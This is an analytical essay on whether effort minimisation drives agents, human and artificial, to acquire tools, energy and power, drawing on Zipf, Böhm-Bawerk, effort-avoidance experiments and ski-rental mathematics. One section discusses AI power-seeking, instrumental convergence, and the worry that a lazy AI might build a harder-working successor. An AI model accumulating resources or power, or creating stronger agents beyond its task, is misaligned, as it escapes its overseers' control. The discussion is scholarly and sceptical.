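# Effort minimisation as a motive for acquiring tools, energy and resources

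## The claim that laziness leads to expansion

Effort minimisation is an agent's tendency to prefer whichever way of getting something takes the least effort. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, including people, animals, firms and some AI systems. Effort is whatever the agent treats as the drawback of acting. For people that means exertion, time or tedium; for an AI system it may mean steps, computation, or a penalty that its developers set in training.

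Laziness, the everyday word for a strong form of this tendency, may drive expansion in any creature that looks far enough ahead. This is a bold claim, because most people regard laziness as a fairly harmless vice and wouldn't expect someone who dislikes work to dig canals or run an empire. People do dislike work, and they have harnessed oxen, burned coal and covered much of the planet with machines, many of them sold on the promise of saving labour. They may have done this in spite of their laziness, because hunger, profit, war and curiosity gave them other reasons. But if laziness itself drives expansion, an AI system that minimised its own effort might gather resources and power in much the same way.

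### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the bolder explanation runs like this:

1. Agents dislike effort and avoid it when they can.
2. An agent that counts future effort as well as present effort will invest. It works harder now to make a tool that spares it work later.
3. The tools that save the most effort draw on energy from outside the agent's own body, or on other people's labour.
4. The agent turns the effort it has saved into more activity.
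5. Each round leaves the agent with more tools, more energy and more command over labour than the last, so resources and power pile up.

These steps need different kinds of support. The claim that agents dislike effort is about motives, and experiments can test it. The investment step is closer to arithmetic, once we know how much work the agent expects to face. The step about outside energy and labour needs evidence from history and physics.

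Unlike the other steps, step 4 is not explained by a dislike of effort. An agent that only wanted less work would use the time it saved to rest, and would stop adding to its tools and fuel once the work was easy enough. To explain endless accumulation, the argument needs another motive or a reason why new work keeps arriving.

### Least effort over time

The Harvard linguist George Kingsley Zipf gave a well-known statement of the investment step in *Human Behavior and the Principle of Least Effort* (1949). Guillaume Ferrero, an Italian philosopher, had written about a law of least effort in 1894, but Zipf wanted to make it the primary principle of all human behaviour, individual and collective. On his opening page, in a definition quoted in *Data from our man Zipf* (Dodds, 2020), Zipf writes that a person solving immediate problems views them against "his probable future problems as estimated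 by himself", and tries to minimise the total work that both will require. Zipf's least effort is therefore least *expected* effort, so someone who foresees little future work has little reason to prepare for it.

Let e₀ be the effort an agent spends today, e₁ the effort it spends tomorrow, and so on. Ordinary, short-sighted laziness means minimising e₀ with little regard for later effort. Minimising effort over time means minimising the expected sum e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + …, even when that requires a larger e₀. Zipf also speaks of minimising the average rate of work. Over a fixed period this is equivalent, because the average is the total divided by the number of days. Over an endless future the total may grow without limit, in which case the agent can only minimise the average.

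Zipf introduces tools early in his account. *Die linguistischen Hypothesen von G.K. Zipf* (Prün 2002), a German survey of Zipf's hypotheses, describes two of his models. In the first, a craftsman in a workshop has many pieces to finish. Some operations recur constantly and others are needed only for a particular piece, and the craftsman must decide how to design the tools and where to keep them. In the second, a ringer stands at one end of a row of bells and must ring one bell in every beat, returning to the starting point before the next. Each bell has a required frequency, which is lower for the distant bells. A ringer who thinks only of the present beat rings all the near bells first and leaves the long runs to the end. Zipf's ringer covers the same total distance but spreads the long runs evenly over the period to avoid an exhausting finish.

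In a joking version of the same idea, Larry Wall, who created the programming language Perl, counted laziness among the virtues of a programmer. His Perl handbook, quoted in the blog post *The Three Virtues*, defines laziness as the quality that makes you "go to great effort to reduce overall energy expenditure". Wall's lazy programmers write labour-saving programs and document them to avoid answering questions later, so few observers would call them lazy.

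The book's evidence for the principle consists largely of statistical regularities in how often people use each word, how many trips they make over a given distance, and how the sizes of cities are distributed. These patterns are compatible with people economising on effort, but they do not measure anyone's effort, and other processes might produce them. Zipf's definition is useful here mainly because it states exactly what a far-sighted lazy agent would be trying to do.

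### Three aims under one word

In his 1991 essay *Viable Societies Do It the Easy Way*, George Walford pointed out that if we took the principle literally and sought the least average work, we would all commit suicide, since death ends all effort. Zipf would presumably reply that the principle concerns the least effort for a given job, and that people take on the job itself to save effort elsewhere, as when they build a road to make travel easier. This did not satisfy Walford, because it doesn't explain why anyone should travel at all. He proposed amending the principle to say that people use the least effort consistent with accomplishing their purpose. Prün similarly reads Zipf as describing a minimum that is always relative to the effect someone wants and the period they have in view.

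The repair matters, because it shows that "laziness" covers at least three aims. Suppose that every plan has an effort cost and a result.

- *Doing as little as possible* means choosing the plan with the lowest effort, whatever becomes of the result.
- *Doing given tasks with the least effort* means choosing the lowest effort among the plans whose result is good enough.
- *Getting the most for a given effort* means fixing the effort and choosing the plan with the best result.

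Take a gardener who waters one vegetable bed by hand. Carrying the cans takes half an hour an evening, which over a summer of ninety evenings adds up to 45 hours. A pipe from the mains would take five hours to lay and then two minutes an evening to operate, or eight hours in all. (Leave digging and weeding out of it.)

A gardener who wants to do as little as possible lets the bed dry out. One who wants to do the given task with the least effort lays the pipe and waters the one bed in eight hours instead of 45, leaving 37 hours free. One who wants the most for a given effort is still willing to work 45 hours, which is enough to pipe and water five beds, using about five times the water and five times the pipe. A short-sighted gardener compares half an hour of carrying with five hours of digging a trench, chooses the can every evening, and has worked the full 45 hours by the end of the summer.

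Only the gardener with five beds goes through all the steps of the argument. The gardener with one piped bed stops after step 3, having invested in a pipe and used mains pressure, which is energy from outside the body. Much of the argument's appeal seems to come from starting with a person who wants to finish the chores and sit down, and ending with a person who wants as much as possible from each hour of work.

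One way to close the gap without changing the aim is for the tasks to grow. If neighbours start asking for vegetables, or the landlord raises the rent, a gardener who only wanted to do the given tasks with little effort will have more of them to do. The task stream, meaning the sequence of tasks an agent has to do or expects to have to do, can change while the agent improves its tools. Walford thought that success itself lengthens it, because overcoming one limitation exposes others. Once a society produces food reliably, for example, distance and terrain start to matter as obstacles to distributing it. This is plausible, though Walford offers it as part of an argument about the prospects of socialism and gives illustrations rather than data. It also concerns whole societies, and the people who face the new limitations may not be the ones who saved the effort.

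*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) criticises agents that gather every scrap of context before starting a trivial job. It measures the waste by comparing the effort an agent used with the least the task required, so an agent might be found to have used five times the necessary effort. But the paper adds that economising "is not the same as always doing less". Its objective is to do given tasks with the least effort that meets a reliability target, so an agent that saved computation by skipping the job would fail.

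### How laziness entered the AI debate

People who worry about advanced AI often fear that it will try too hard, and some have considered whether laziness would help. In the forum post *Laziness in AI*, Henage proposed a penalty on hard work as one further safeguard. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that a lazy AI might build a harder-working one to do its work.

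Satisficing is an older proposal with a similar appeal. A satisficer is an agent that stops looking for better outcomes once a result is good enough, whereas a maximiser takes the best outcome it can get. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives the example of an agent that wants an expected nine paperclips and is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. He nevertheless concludes that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximisers.

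A satisficer has a limit on the results it wants, but it need not be lazy. It could work very hard to reach a modest target, or take a laborious route when an easy one would have done. A commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that the definition does not settle what the agent does when it has two ways of satisfying its goal. If we add the rule that it takes the easier way, we get an agent that does given tasks with the least effort.

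The reason for suspecting even modest agents of expansion is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow summarises it as the thesis that a wide range of ends have common means. In a much-quoted 2012 formulation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that because certain things would help with a wide range of final goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

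Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad cares about other things too. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power is useful to many agents, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to establish the third. The same caution applies to the argument from laziness, because showing that coal or computing power would save an agent effort does not show that the agent will acquire it, much less that it will keep acquiring more.

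Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including against the wishes of others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the first part of this definition precise. He treats an agent's position as a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible final outcome. One position confers more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. Tarsney models an agent whose goals are unknown by drawing its preferences at random, with no bias towards any particular outcome. Such an agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept some small risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that extra money, energy or computing power might widen an agent's options in roughly this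 way, but admits that this is a considerable idealisation and that most real choices involve trade-offs.

A lazy agent has to weigh the effort an ability requires against the effort it saves. Gallow remarks, in a passage that Tarsney quotes, that "cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable", but few abilities meet that condition for an agent that dislikes effort. Suppose the description of each outcome includes how much work the agent did to reach it. An agent that works to acquire a generator then gives up every outcome in which it never did that work. Its new options no longer include all of its old ones, so Tarsney's result does not determine which position it will prefer. That depends on how much work the generator takes to acquire and run, how much it saves on each task, and how many tasks the agent expects.

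## What people economise when they avoid effort

The law of less work, which the psychologist Clark Hull stated in 1943, is a more testable version of the argument's first step, the dislike of effort. Under this law, if two courses of action bring the same reward equally often, an animal will gradually learn to choose the one that takes less work.

The argument from laziness only needs people to see effort as a drawback, so that an easier route to the same result attracts them. They need not hate all exertion, and they may work very hard when the reward is large enough. But their choice of tools depends on what they want to avoid, since someone who wants to spare their muscles will choose different tools from someone who wants to save time or escape boredom.

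### Choosing the easier task

Most early tests of the law involved physical work. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, tested it for mental work. In their first experiment, 43 people turned over 500 cards on a screen, choosing freely between two decks each time. Each card showed a coloured number. If the number was blue, they said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck the colour matched that of the previous card 90% of the time, so people could mostly continue with the same task. In the other deck it matched only 10% of the time, so they usually had to switch tasks. Nobody told the participants about the difference. On average they chose the easier deck on 68% of trials, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one.

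People might have chosen the easier deck for reasons other than a dislike of effort, and Kool and colleagues tried to exclude several. In case people wanted to go home early, the experimenters told them that the session would last an hour however fast they worked. Participants might have wanted to avoid mistakes, but the 14 who made proportionally more mistakes on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. They might also have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see, but the 12 who said they had noticed no difference in switching, even after hearing about it, chose the easier deck 71% of the time.

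A few people seemed to prefer the harder deck, but they may have just liked its colour or its side of the screen. In a later experiment, Kool and colleagues changed the look and position of the options eight times per session, and nobody strongly preferred the harder one. The preference for easy work also extended to arithmetic, where 16 people given a choice of subtraction problems chose those that needed no carrying 73% of the time.

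The basic result also appeared in a much larger sample. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose between similar options and took the easier one 65% of the time. People with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more, so people do not avoid effort only because they find the task too difficult.

People seem to avoid the harder of two tasks more strongly when the difference in difficulty is larger. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, participants could follow a simple colour cue or make a more demanding judgement of quantity, and they chose the colour cue 87% of the time. In two experiments reported in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, the options differed only a little in difficulty. Most participants had little preference between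 them, and some preferred the harder one.

In all these experiments, people avoided imminent effort. Nobody could do extra work early in the session to make the rest easier. The results therefore support a dislike of effort, which even a short-sighted agent might have, but do not show whether people minimise their expected total work, as Zipf supposed.

### Walking with less energy

People normally walk at a step frequency that uses close to the least energy for their speed. This could be a habit built up over years of walking, so Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015), in *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, changed which frequency used the least energy. Their participants walked on a treadmill in a light robotic exoskeleton that resisted the movement of their knees. In one setting, the resistance increased with step frequency, so slower steps used the least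 energy. In the other, it decreased as step frequency rose, so quicker steps did.

For the first twelve minutes the participants walked as before, although a small adjustment would have saved them energy. The experimenters then had them try faster and slower steps for fifteen minutes, partly to a metronome. After that, the walkers shifted of their own accord towards the gait that used less energy. In the first setting they took steps 5.7% less often and used 8.1% less energy than their old gait would have required. In the second they took steps 6.9% more often and used 4.0% less energy.

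A metronome held the walkers at a tempo with very little resistance. Within seconds of it stopping, they moved to a gait that put more resistance on the leg but used less energy overall, so they were not just trying to escape the resistance.

This is good evidence that people save energy even when the amounts are small. But the treadmill ran at a fixed 1.25 metres per second, so the walkers could not have saved any time by working harder. The first twelve minutes also suggest a limit to the argument from laziness, since someone may dislike effort and still keep a habit that wastes energy because they have never tried the alternative. Selinger and colleagues suggest that this may matter less outside the laboratory, where changes of speed and terrain force people to vary their steps.

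### More energy for less time

*The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies* (Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2021) found that people exert themselves more than other apes to get food, even with tools. We might expect the opposite if people mainly wanted to save bodily energy. The study compared wild orangutans, gorillas and chimpanzees with the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, and the Tsimane of Bolivia, who also farm. For the humans, the researchers used portable breathing equipment to measure the energy used in tasks such as digging and chopping, subtracted what the body uses at rest, and multiplied the result by the time people spent on each task. For the apes, they combined observations of foraging time and distance travelled with earlier measurements of the energy used in walking and climbing.

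Hadza men spent about 709 kilocalories a day on getting, preparing and eating food, and Tsimane men about 603, compared with 152 to 293 for male apes. Hadza women spent about 474 and Tsimane women about 253, compared with 76 to 168 for female apes. The humans obtained roughly 5 to 16 kilocalories for each one they spent and the apes roughly 8 to 16, so the humans were no more energy-efficient, but they were much faster. The apes spent seven to eight hours a day on subsistence, whereas in a wider sample of small-scale societies hunter-gatherers averaged 4.5 hours and farmers 4.1.

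A simple energy-saving account does not easily explain how humans forage. Suppose a forager can get food in two ways. The first takes eight hours, uses 200 kilocalories and brings in 2,000. The second takes four hours, uses 600 and brings in 6,000. Both return ten kilocalories for each one used, so a forager who cared only about energy efficiency would have no reason to prefer the second, and one who wanted to exert themselves as little as possible in a day would choose the first. Human foraging looks much more like the second method, whose advantage is that it yields 1,500 kilocalories an hour instead of 250.

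Humans, for example, use far less energy per kilometre than a chimpanzee walking on two legs. A 50-kilogram person who walked only a chimpanzee's daily 2.5 kilometres would use about 80 kilocalories less than with a chimpanzee's gait. Hadza men walk about 14 kilometres a day, which at that weight takes about 270 kilocalories, roughly twice what the shorter distance would take with a chimpanzee's gait. Kraft and colleagues conclude that humans put most of their gains in efficiency into more intensive foraging.

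The comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show what any individual forager was trying to save. Adult humans also feed children and other members of the group, which apes hardly do, so some of their extra exertion goes into getting extra food. The apes' food intake is an estimate based partly on zoo animals, although observations of feeding in the wild gave the same pattern. The comparison also counts only the energy people burn in their own bodies. Including firewood and the work of hunting dogs would have made the humans look even less energy-efficient.

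Saving time does not explain everything either. In another experiment by Kool and colleagues, people could win a game by either filling or clearing a board of 88 cells. Each of two keys added or removed four pieces depending on the colour of the pieces, which changed at random. Players therefore had to keep a rule in mind, and needed the opposite rule if they changed their goal. In about three-quarters of the games, the number of pieces changed abruptly. A player who had been filling the board might then find it almost empty, so that clearing it would usually be quicker.

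At the start of a game, players chose the slower goal 34% of the time. After a jump that made their existing goal the slower one, they kept to it 43% of the time. The gap persisted in games where players otherwise pursued a consistent goal, so inattention probably doesn't explain it. The gap is modest, and most players switched, but some accepted a slower goal to avoid a mental adjustment.

### Whether effort feels bad

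Perhaps people avoid effort to spare themselves the unpleasantness of working. Choices alone cannot settle this, because someone might choose the easier deck without minding the harder one. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) therefore used people's reports of their experience. It combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 different tasks, from testing equipment to working in virtual reality, and then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. One item measures effort, and another measures how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed or annoyed the person felt.

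Tasks that people rated one point higher for effort scored on average 0.85 points higher for these negative feelings. The relationship was weaker in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America, but it was still clear, and it varied little with education, work experience or how much control people had over the task. But the average score for negative feelings was only about 35 on a hundred-point scale, so most of these tasks were not severely unpleasant.

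The researchers did not vary the effort themselves, and they analysed group averages, so the result may not hold for each individual. People who felt annoyed may also have inferred from their annoyance that the task took effort. Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) make a more basic objection in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, arguing that the effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely someone is thinking, and that the tasks may not have included thinking that people began of their own accord. This seems a serious problem for the claim that mental effort is inherently unpleasant, but it is less of a problem for the argument from laziness, which is mostly about work that people have to do anyway.

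Effort and unpleasantness can also diverge during a single task. As participants in *Mental effort and discomfort* worked on a demanding memory task, their ratings of effort tended to fall while their ratings of discomfort rose. Only discomfort predicted whether they would be willing to repeat the task. If this is typical, people who seem to be avoiding effort may often be avoiding the discomfort that usually accompanies it. That discomfort can be considerable. *Bumpy ride ahead* cites an experiment by Vogel and colleagues in which people accepted some physical pain in exchange for less mental work.

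### The effort paradox

People also climb mountains and do crosswords in their spare time. In a 2018 review, Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola called this the effort paradox: people tend to avoid effort, but they also seek it out and value it.

In the number-sorting experiment of *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of the participants kept choosing the effortful option even when it could not earn them any more money. When asked why, participants said that the task was interesting, that they didn't want to sit waiting with nothing to do, or that they wanted to stay in practice. The task may also have been too easy to be worth avoiding, and some people may have wanted to impress the experimenter.

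Experience can also make animals more willing to work. David and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which one group of rats had to run back and forth along an alley five times for a reward, and another group only once. The first group then worked harder at an unrelated task, pressing a lever. Each group had only five rats, but many later experiments had similar results. They suggest that effort can deter animals less when it has regularly been rewarded, though they don't show whether the rats enjoyed it.

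People often value a result more after working for it, perhaps because they want to justify the effort. According to *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, this happens when the reward is their own, but effort still lowers the value they place on a reward that goes to someone else.

David and colleagues think that people choose demanding activities despite the effort. In their view, a chess player enjoys winning and improving, and these pleasures outweigh the strain of thinking. This is plausible for chess but hard to refute, since we can suppose a hidden reward wherever someone chooses hard work. Another possibility is that doing nothing is sometimes more unpleasant than working, as it seems to have been for the people who sorted numbers to avoid sitting idle.

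The argument from laziness can hold under either explanation, because people who enjoy some kinds of effort still have reason to reduce the kinds they don't. But it applies to fewer cases. A mountaineer gains nothing from a cable car if the climb was the point of the trip. A gardener who likes digging but hates carrying water might lay a pipe and then dig another bed, without wanting to work less overall.

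## When making a tool saves effort over time

Making a tool takes extra work now, so a dislike of effort gives someone a reason to make one only if they also count the effort they will face later.

The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in *The Positive Theory of Capital* (1888), treated this exchange of work now for ease later as the basis of all investment. His chapter *The Nature of Capital* describes a peasant whose spring is some distance from the house. The peasant can walk to the spring whenever thirsty and drink from a cupped hand. Another option is to carve a pail from a log and carry home a day's supply, but this requires an axe, a felled tree and perhaps a day of carving. The third is to fell several trees, hollow them out and lay them end to end as a pipe that carries water to the door.

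Böhm-Bawerk calls the pail and the pipe roundabout methods because the labour first goes into making something nobody wants for its own sake. In his view, they yield either more product with the same labour or the same product with less labour. Someone who wants to do given tasks with the least effort cares only about the second advantage. The pipe has both, since it also brings more water than the peasant ever carried.

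He concedes that economic theory cannot prove that roundabout methods are better, and bases the claim on practical experience. This is sensible, because many roundabout methods waste time and people tend to remember the ones that worked. The peasant needs some way to tell beforehand which methods will work.

### The break-even rule

Let k be the effort of making a tool and n the number of times the agent will use it. Each use takes effort c without the tool and c′ with it. Doing the work without the tool costs nc in total, and doing it with the tool costs k + nc′. The tool therefore saves effort if

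n(c − c′) > k.

Böhm-Bawerk's only figure for the peasant is the day of carving, so the figures here are invented. Fetching water by hand takes 60 minutes a day. A pail takes 600 minutes to make and cuts this to 20 minutes a day. A pipe takes a further 12,000 minutes to make and cuts it to 1 minute a day.

| Method | Minutes to make | Minutes a day | Total after 10 days | After 100 days | After 1,000 days |
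|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0 | 60 | 600 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Pail | 600 | 20 | 800 | 2,600 | 20,600 |
| Pail, then pipe | 12,600 | 1 | 12,610 | 12,700 | 13,600 |

The pail saves 40 minutes a day, so after 15 days it has saved as much time as it took to make. The pipe saves a further 19 minutes a day and takes about 632 days to reach that point.

The pipe would make up for the work of building it much sooner if the peasant had no pail. Compared with drinking from the hand, it saves 59 minutes a day, which would make up for the 12,000 minutes of work in about 204 days. But the pail already saves most of that daily effort, leaving less for the pipe to save. This happens whenever two tools serve the same task, and it is a reason to doubt that each tool leads naturally to a bigger one.

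Even for a peasant who is certain to build the pipe, a pail is just worth carving. The pipe takes 20 days to build at ten hours' work a day. In that time a pail would save 800 minutes of walking, and it takes 600 minutes to carve.

The rule depends on accurate estimates of effort. The effort of making a tool includes learning to use it, and the effort of each use includes a share of the repairs. The axe is harder to account for because it is mainly used to make other tools. It might take too long to make for one pail alone, but still be well worth making for a pail, a pipe and a winter's firewood.

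### Counting later effort for less

The break-even rule treats a minute of walking next year as equal to a minute of carving today, but few people do. In the preface to his English translation, William Smart summarises Böhm-Bawerk's explanation that people undervalue the future because they lack imagination, lack willpower and feel that life is uncertain. Böhm-Bawerk was explaining why lenders can charge interest, but the same reasons apply to effort. The first two look like failings, but the third is often sound, since the peasant may die, move away or lose the house.

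A discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, says how much effort one day later counts compared with effort now. Suppose a tool saves s minutes every day for ever, starting tomorrow. Tomorrow's saving is worth s·d today, the next day's is worth s·d², and so on. Call the total V:

V = s·d + s·d² + s·d³ + …

Multiplying V by d gives the same series without its first term. So V − dV = s·d, which means that V = s·d/(1 − d), and the tool is worth making if

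s·d/(1 − d) > k.

At d = 0.99, the fraction d/(1 − d) is 99. The 40 minutes a day the pail saves are then worth 3,960 minutes now, far more than the 600 it takes to make. The 19 minutes a day the pipe saves are worth only 1,881, so the peasant makes the pail and never builds the pipe. At d = 0.999, the fraction is 999, the pipe's saving is worth 18,981 minutes, and the peasant makes both.

Because the two discount factors compound daily, the small difference between them becomes large over a year. At 0.99, effort a year from now counts for less than 3% of effort today, and at 0.999 it counts for about 69%. The pail is worth making at any discount factor above 0.9375, but the pipe only above about 0.9984. Patience therefore matters a great deal for large investments with slow returns, and hardly at all for small, handy ones.

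The fraction d/(1 − d) replaces the n of the simpler rule. A peasant with a discount factor of 0.99 treats an endless future as if it held 99 more days of fetching water. A perfectly patient peasant would use the same number if there were a 1% chance each day that the need for water would end, because that is the expected number of further days. An observer who sees the peasant carrying a pail year after year cannot tell from this alone whether the peasant is impatient or expects to be evicted.

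A constant discount factor gives no reason to put the work off. Waiting a day multiplies both the effort of making the tool and the effort it saves by d, so it only shrinks the gain. But suppose the peasant also counts all effort after today at half its value, on top of d = 0.99. Carving the pail today then takes 600 minutes and saves half of 3,960, a gain of 1,380. Carving it tomorrow seems better, with a gain of about 1,663, because the carving now counts for half as well. When tomorrow comes, the peasant will prefer the day after. Economists call this present bias, and it can keep someone from ever making a tool they think worthwhile.

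### When nobody knows how long the need will last

Often an agent does not know how many times it will need a tool. Computer scientists study this as the ski-rental problem, which *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018) describes. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $B, but does not know how many days, D, the skiing will last. With hindsight, the least the skier could have paid is the smaller of $D and $B.

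Suppose skis cost $1 a day to rent and B dollars to buy. The skier rents for B − 1 days and buys on the morning of day B, when another day's rent would bring the total to the purchase price. If the skiing ends before then, the skier has paid only rent, which is the least possible amount. If it continues, the skier has paid B − 1 dollars in rent and B dollars for the skis, or 2B − 1 dollars in total, when buying at the outset would have cost B dollars. The skier therefore always pays less than twice the least possible amount. With $10 skis, the worst outcome is paying $19 instead of $10.

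No other fixed rule gives a better guarantee. Any rule that ever leads to a purchase names some day j for it, and the worst luck is for the snow to melt that evening. The skier has then paid j − 1 + B. If j is less than B, renting throughout would have cost only j, and if j is more than B, buying at once would have cost only B. In both cases the ratio is worse than it is when j equals B. (A skier who never buys can end up paying any multiple of the price.)

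The skier can do better on average by choosing the purchase day at random, giving more weight to later days up to day B, so that no season length always ends just after the purchase. Karlin, Manasse and colleagues proved in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems* (1990) that this reduces the expected cost to e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the best cost in hindsight, and that no random rule can guarantee less. They were studying computer programs that wait for another program to release a shared resource. A waiting program can keep checking, which wastes time, or step aside and spend a fixed amount of time restarting later. If it checks for up to as long as the restart would take and then steps aside, it never wastes more than twice the minimum time.

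The random rule, however, can cost more than twice the lowest possible cost, which the fixed rule never does. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) calculates that the chance of this is about 38% when the skiing lasts about half as long as it would take to justify buying.

The peasant's pail differs from skis because the peasant still has to walk to the spring after making it. The equivalent rule is to wait until the effort the pail would have saved equals the effort of making it, which takes 15 days. If the need for water ended immediately after the carving, the peasant would have spent 900 minutes walking and 600 carving, whereas drinking from the hand throughout would have taken only the 900 minutes of walking. The total is 1.67 times the effort of the best choice, and the ratio falls if the need continues.

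*Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (Cui and Dinitz, 2025) discusses tools that remove only part of the work, such as a more efficient machine that still costs something to run. If a is the fraction of the effort that remains after buying the tool, the best random rule has an expected total effort of at most e/(e − 1 + a) times the least possible in hindsight. For the pail, a is one third, which gives about 1.32. Unlike the skier, an agent following this rule sometimes never buys, because it loses less by going without a tool that would save only part of the effort.

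*Rent, Lease or Buy* (Lotker, Patt-Shamir and Rawitz, 2008) analyses the kind of choice posed by the hand, pail and pipe together, where each option takes more effort to obtain and less to use than the one before. In hindsight, the best option depends only on how long the need lasts: the hand for up to 15 days, the pail from then until day 632, and the pipe for anything longer. Without knowing the duration in advance, an agent that moves up one option at a time, adding only the difference in the effort needed to obtain each, can keep its expected total effort within 1.58 times the minimum. The paper also cites an earlier rule without randomness that stays within twice the minimum.

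Even a little information improves these guarantees. If the skier knows that trips last on average half as many days as the skis cost in dollars, the ratio falls from 1.58 to about 1.35, according to a formula in *The Transactional Conflict Problem*. An agent that repeatedly faces similar needs can also learn from them. In the simplest method that Karlin and colleagues describe, the agent considers only the previous need. If that need lasted long enough to justify buying, the agent buys at once this time, and otherwise it waits as before. In the worst case, this costs three times as much as the best choice, but using a longer record of past needs usually makes the method much better.

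An agent that follows the ski-rental rule doesn't have to estimate its future problems, as Zipf's far-sighted agent does, so the argument from laziness requires less foresight than it seemed to. The agent only has to keep a running total of the effort the tool would have saved so far, and make the tool once that total is large enough. It must still be willing to work harder that day than it otherwise would, so short-sighted laziness remains an obstacle.

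### Where people depart from the rule

Archaeologists have applied a similar calculation to foragers. *The effect of handling time on subsistence technology* (Bright, Ugan and Hunsaker, 2002) presents the Tech Investment Model, which derives how much time a person should invest in each tool. The model assumes that most food-getting tools reduce handling time, roughly the time needed to catch and process food once someone has found it. In a first test, data from the Great Basin in the western United States agreed with the model's general expectations, though the paper describes the data as preliminary. Such agreement is also weak evidence that individual toolmakers calculated anything, since wasteful tools may simply have gone out of use.

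People who use a program every day would save time in the long run by learning it properly, but they are often too busy using it to stop and learn. In 1987 John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson called this the paradox of the active user and gave two reasons for it. Users care about finishing the document in front of them, so time spent learning feels lost. They also interpret a new program through what they already know, and so miss ways it would let them work differently.

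The second habit can persist despite long experience. In 2004 Wai-Tat Fu and Wayne Gray described "stable suboptimal performance". One of their examples was an expert architect who drew on a computer using the same steps as on paper.

Typing is a good test of the paradox because the person has already made the effort to learn the skill. *Melioration and the Transition from Touch-Typing Training to Everyday Use*, by Yechiam, Erev and colleagues, starts from the finding that people who have learned to touch-type often don't keep it up. It attributes this to melioration, a tendency to choose whatever works best at the moment. Just after training, looking at the keys can still be faster than touch-typing. Someone who chooses the faster method for each letter or memo never gets the practice that would have made touch-typing faster.

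Another cause of the decline is that a skill, like a wooden pipe, deteriorates without upkeep. Yechiam and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which trainees practised for 60 to 80 hours and then did not use a typewriter. Their speed had dropped by about 30% when the experimenters tested them as little as one month later, even though they had not gone back to a worse method.

The same preference for immediate gains appears on a much smaller scale. Veksler, Gray and Schoelles discuss the hypothesis that people doing routine tasks tend to choose whichever sequence of movements and glances saves a few milliseconds, even when they then do worse on the task as a whole.

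People who ignore a better method are not always making a mistake. Suppose a keyboard command saves five seconds, someone would use it ten times a day, and learning it takes ten minutes. The time saved equals the time spent learning after 12 days, so most office workers should learn it. But the user doesn't know these figures in advance. Looking for a better method also takes effort, and many searches find nothing. The walkers on Selinger's treadmill kept their wasteful gait for a similar reason, until the experimenters made them try others. Refusing a better method is clearly short-sighted only when people know of it, have tried it and still expect to need it often.

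People can also put too much effort into making tools. A programmer may spend a day automating a job that takes five minutes a month. If the programmer enjoyed the day, the tool may still save effort overall, because making it felt like almost no effort. When AI agents write their own tools, experimenters can measure more directly both the effort spent writing them and the effort they save.

### Why a fixed amount of work justifies only so many tools

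Suppose an agent has N tasks left, each taking effort c, and no more will arrive. Tools can save at most Nc, the total effort of the remaining tasks, so an agent that minimises effort over time will never put more than Nc into making them. If every tool takes at least some minimum effort to make, the number worth making is also limited.

The limit tightens as the agent's tools improve. When the peasant has a pail and a discount factor of 0.99, the remaining work takes 20 minutes a day, equivalent to 1,980 minutes now. No further invention that takes more than 33 hours to make can be worthwhile, even if it eliminates that work entirely. The more patient peasant who has built the pipe has one minute of work a day left, equivalent to 999 minutes now, and should refuse any improvement that takes more than about 17 hours. The same limit applies to acquiring fuel, land or computing power to save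 effort, and opposition from others would make each acquisition harder to justify.

The Santa Fe Institute's *In search of the optimal toolkit* (2025) describes a mathematical model, built by the anthropologist Marcus Hamilton and his colleagues, of the trade-off between the usefulness of tools and the effort of developing them. In the model, the number of problems a society faces determines the size of the toolkit it needs. As a society adds tools, they become more specialised and each solves a narrower range of problems. A harpoon, for example, has more parts to make than a sharp stick and fewer uses. In data from small-scale farming and foraging societies, the researchers found the same less-than-proportional relationships wherever the societies lived. Böhm-Bawerk had expected something like this for production in general, since he thought that longer roundabout processes yield more but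 at a diminishing rate.

The limit depends on total later effort being finite or on the agent discounting it. If the peasant will need water forever and doesn't discount future effort, a gadget that saves one second a day will eventually save more work than it took to make, however much that was. Such a peasant might keep improving the pipe forever. In practice, upkeep would stop this. If every gadget needs at least a few seconds of maintenance a day, only a limited number can fit into the 60 minutes the peasant set out to save.

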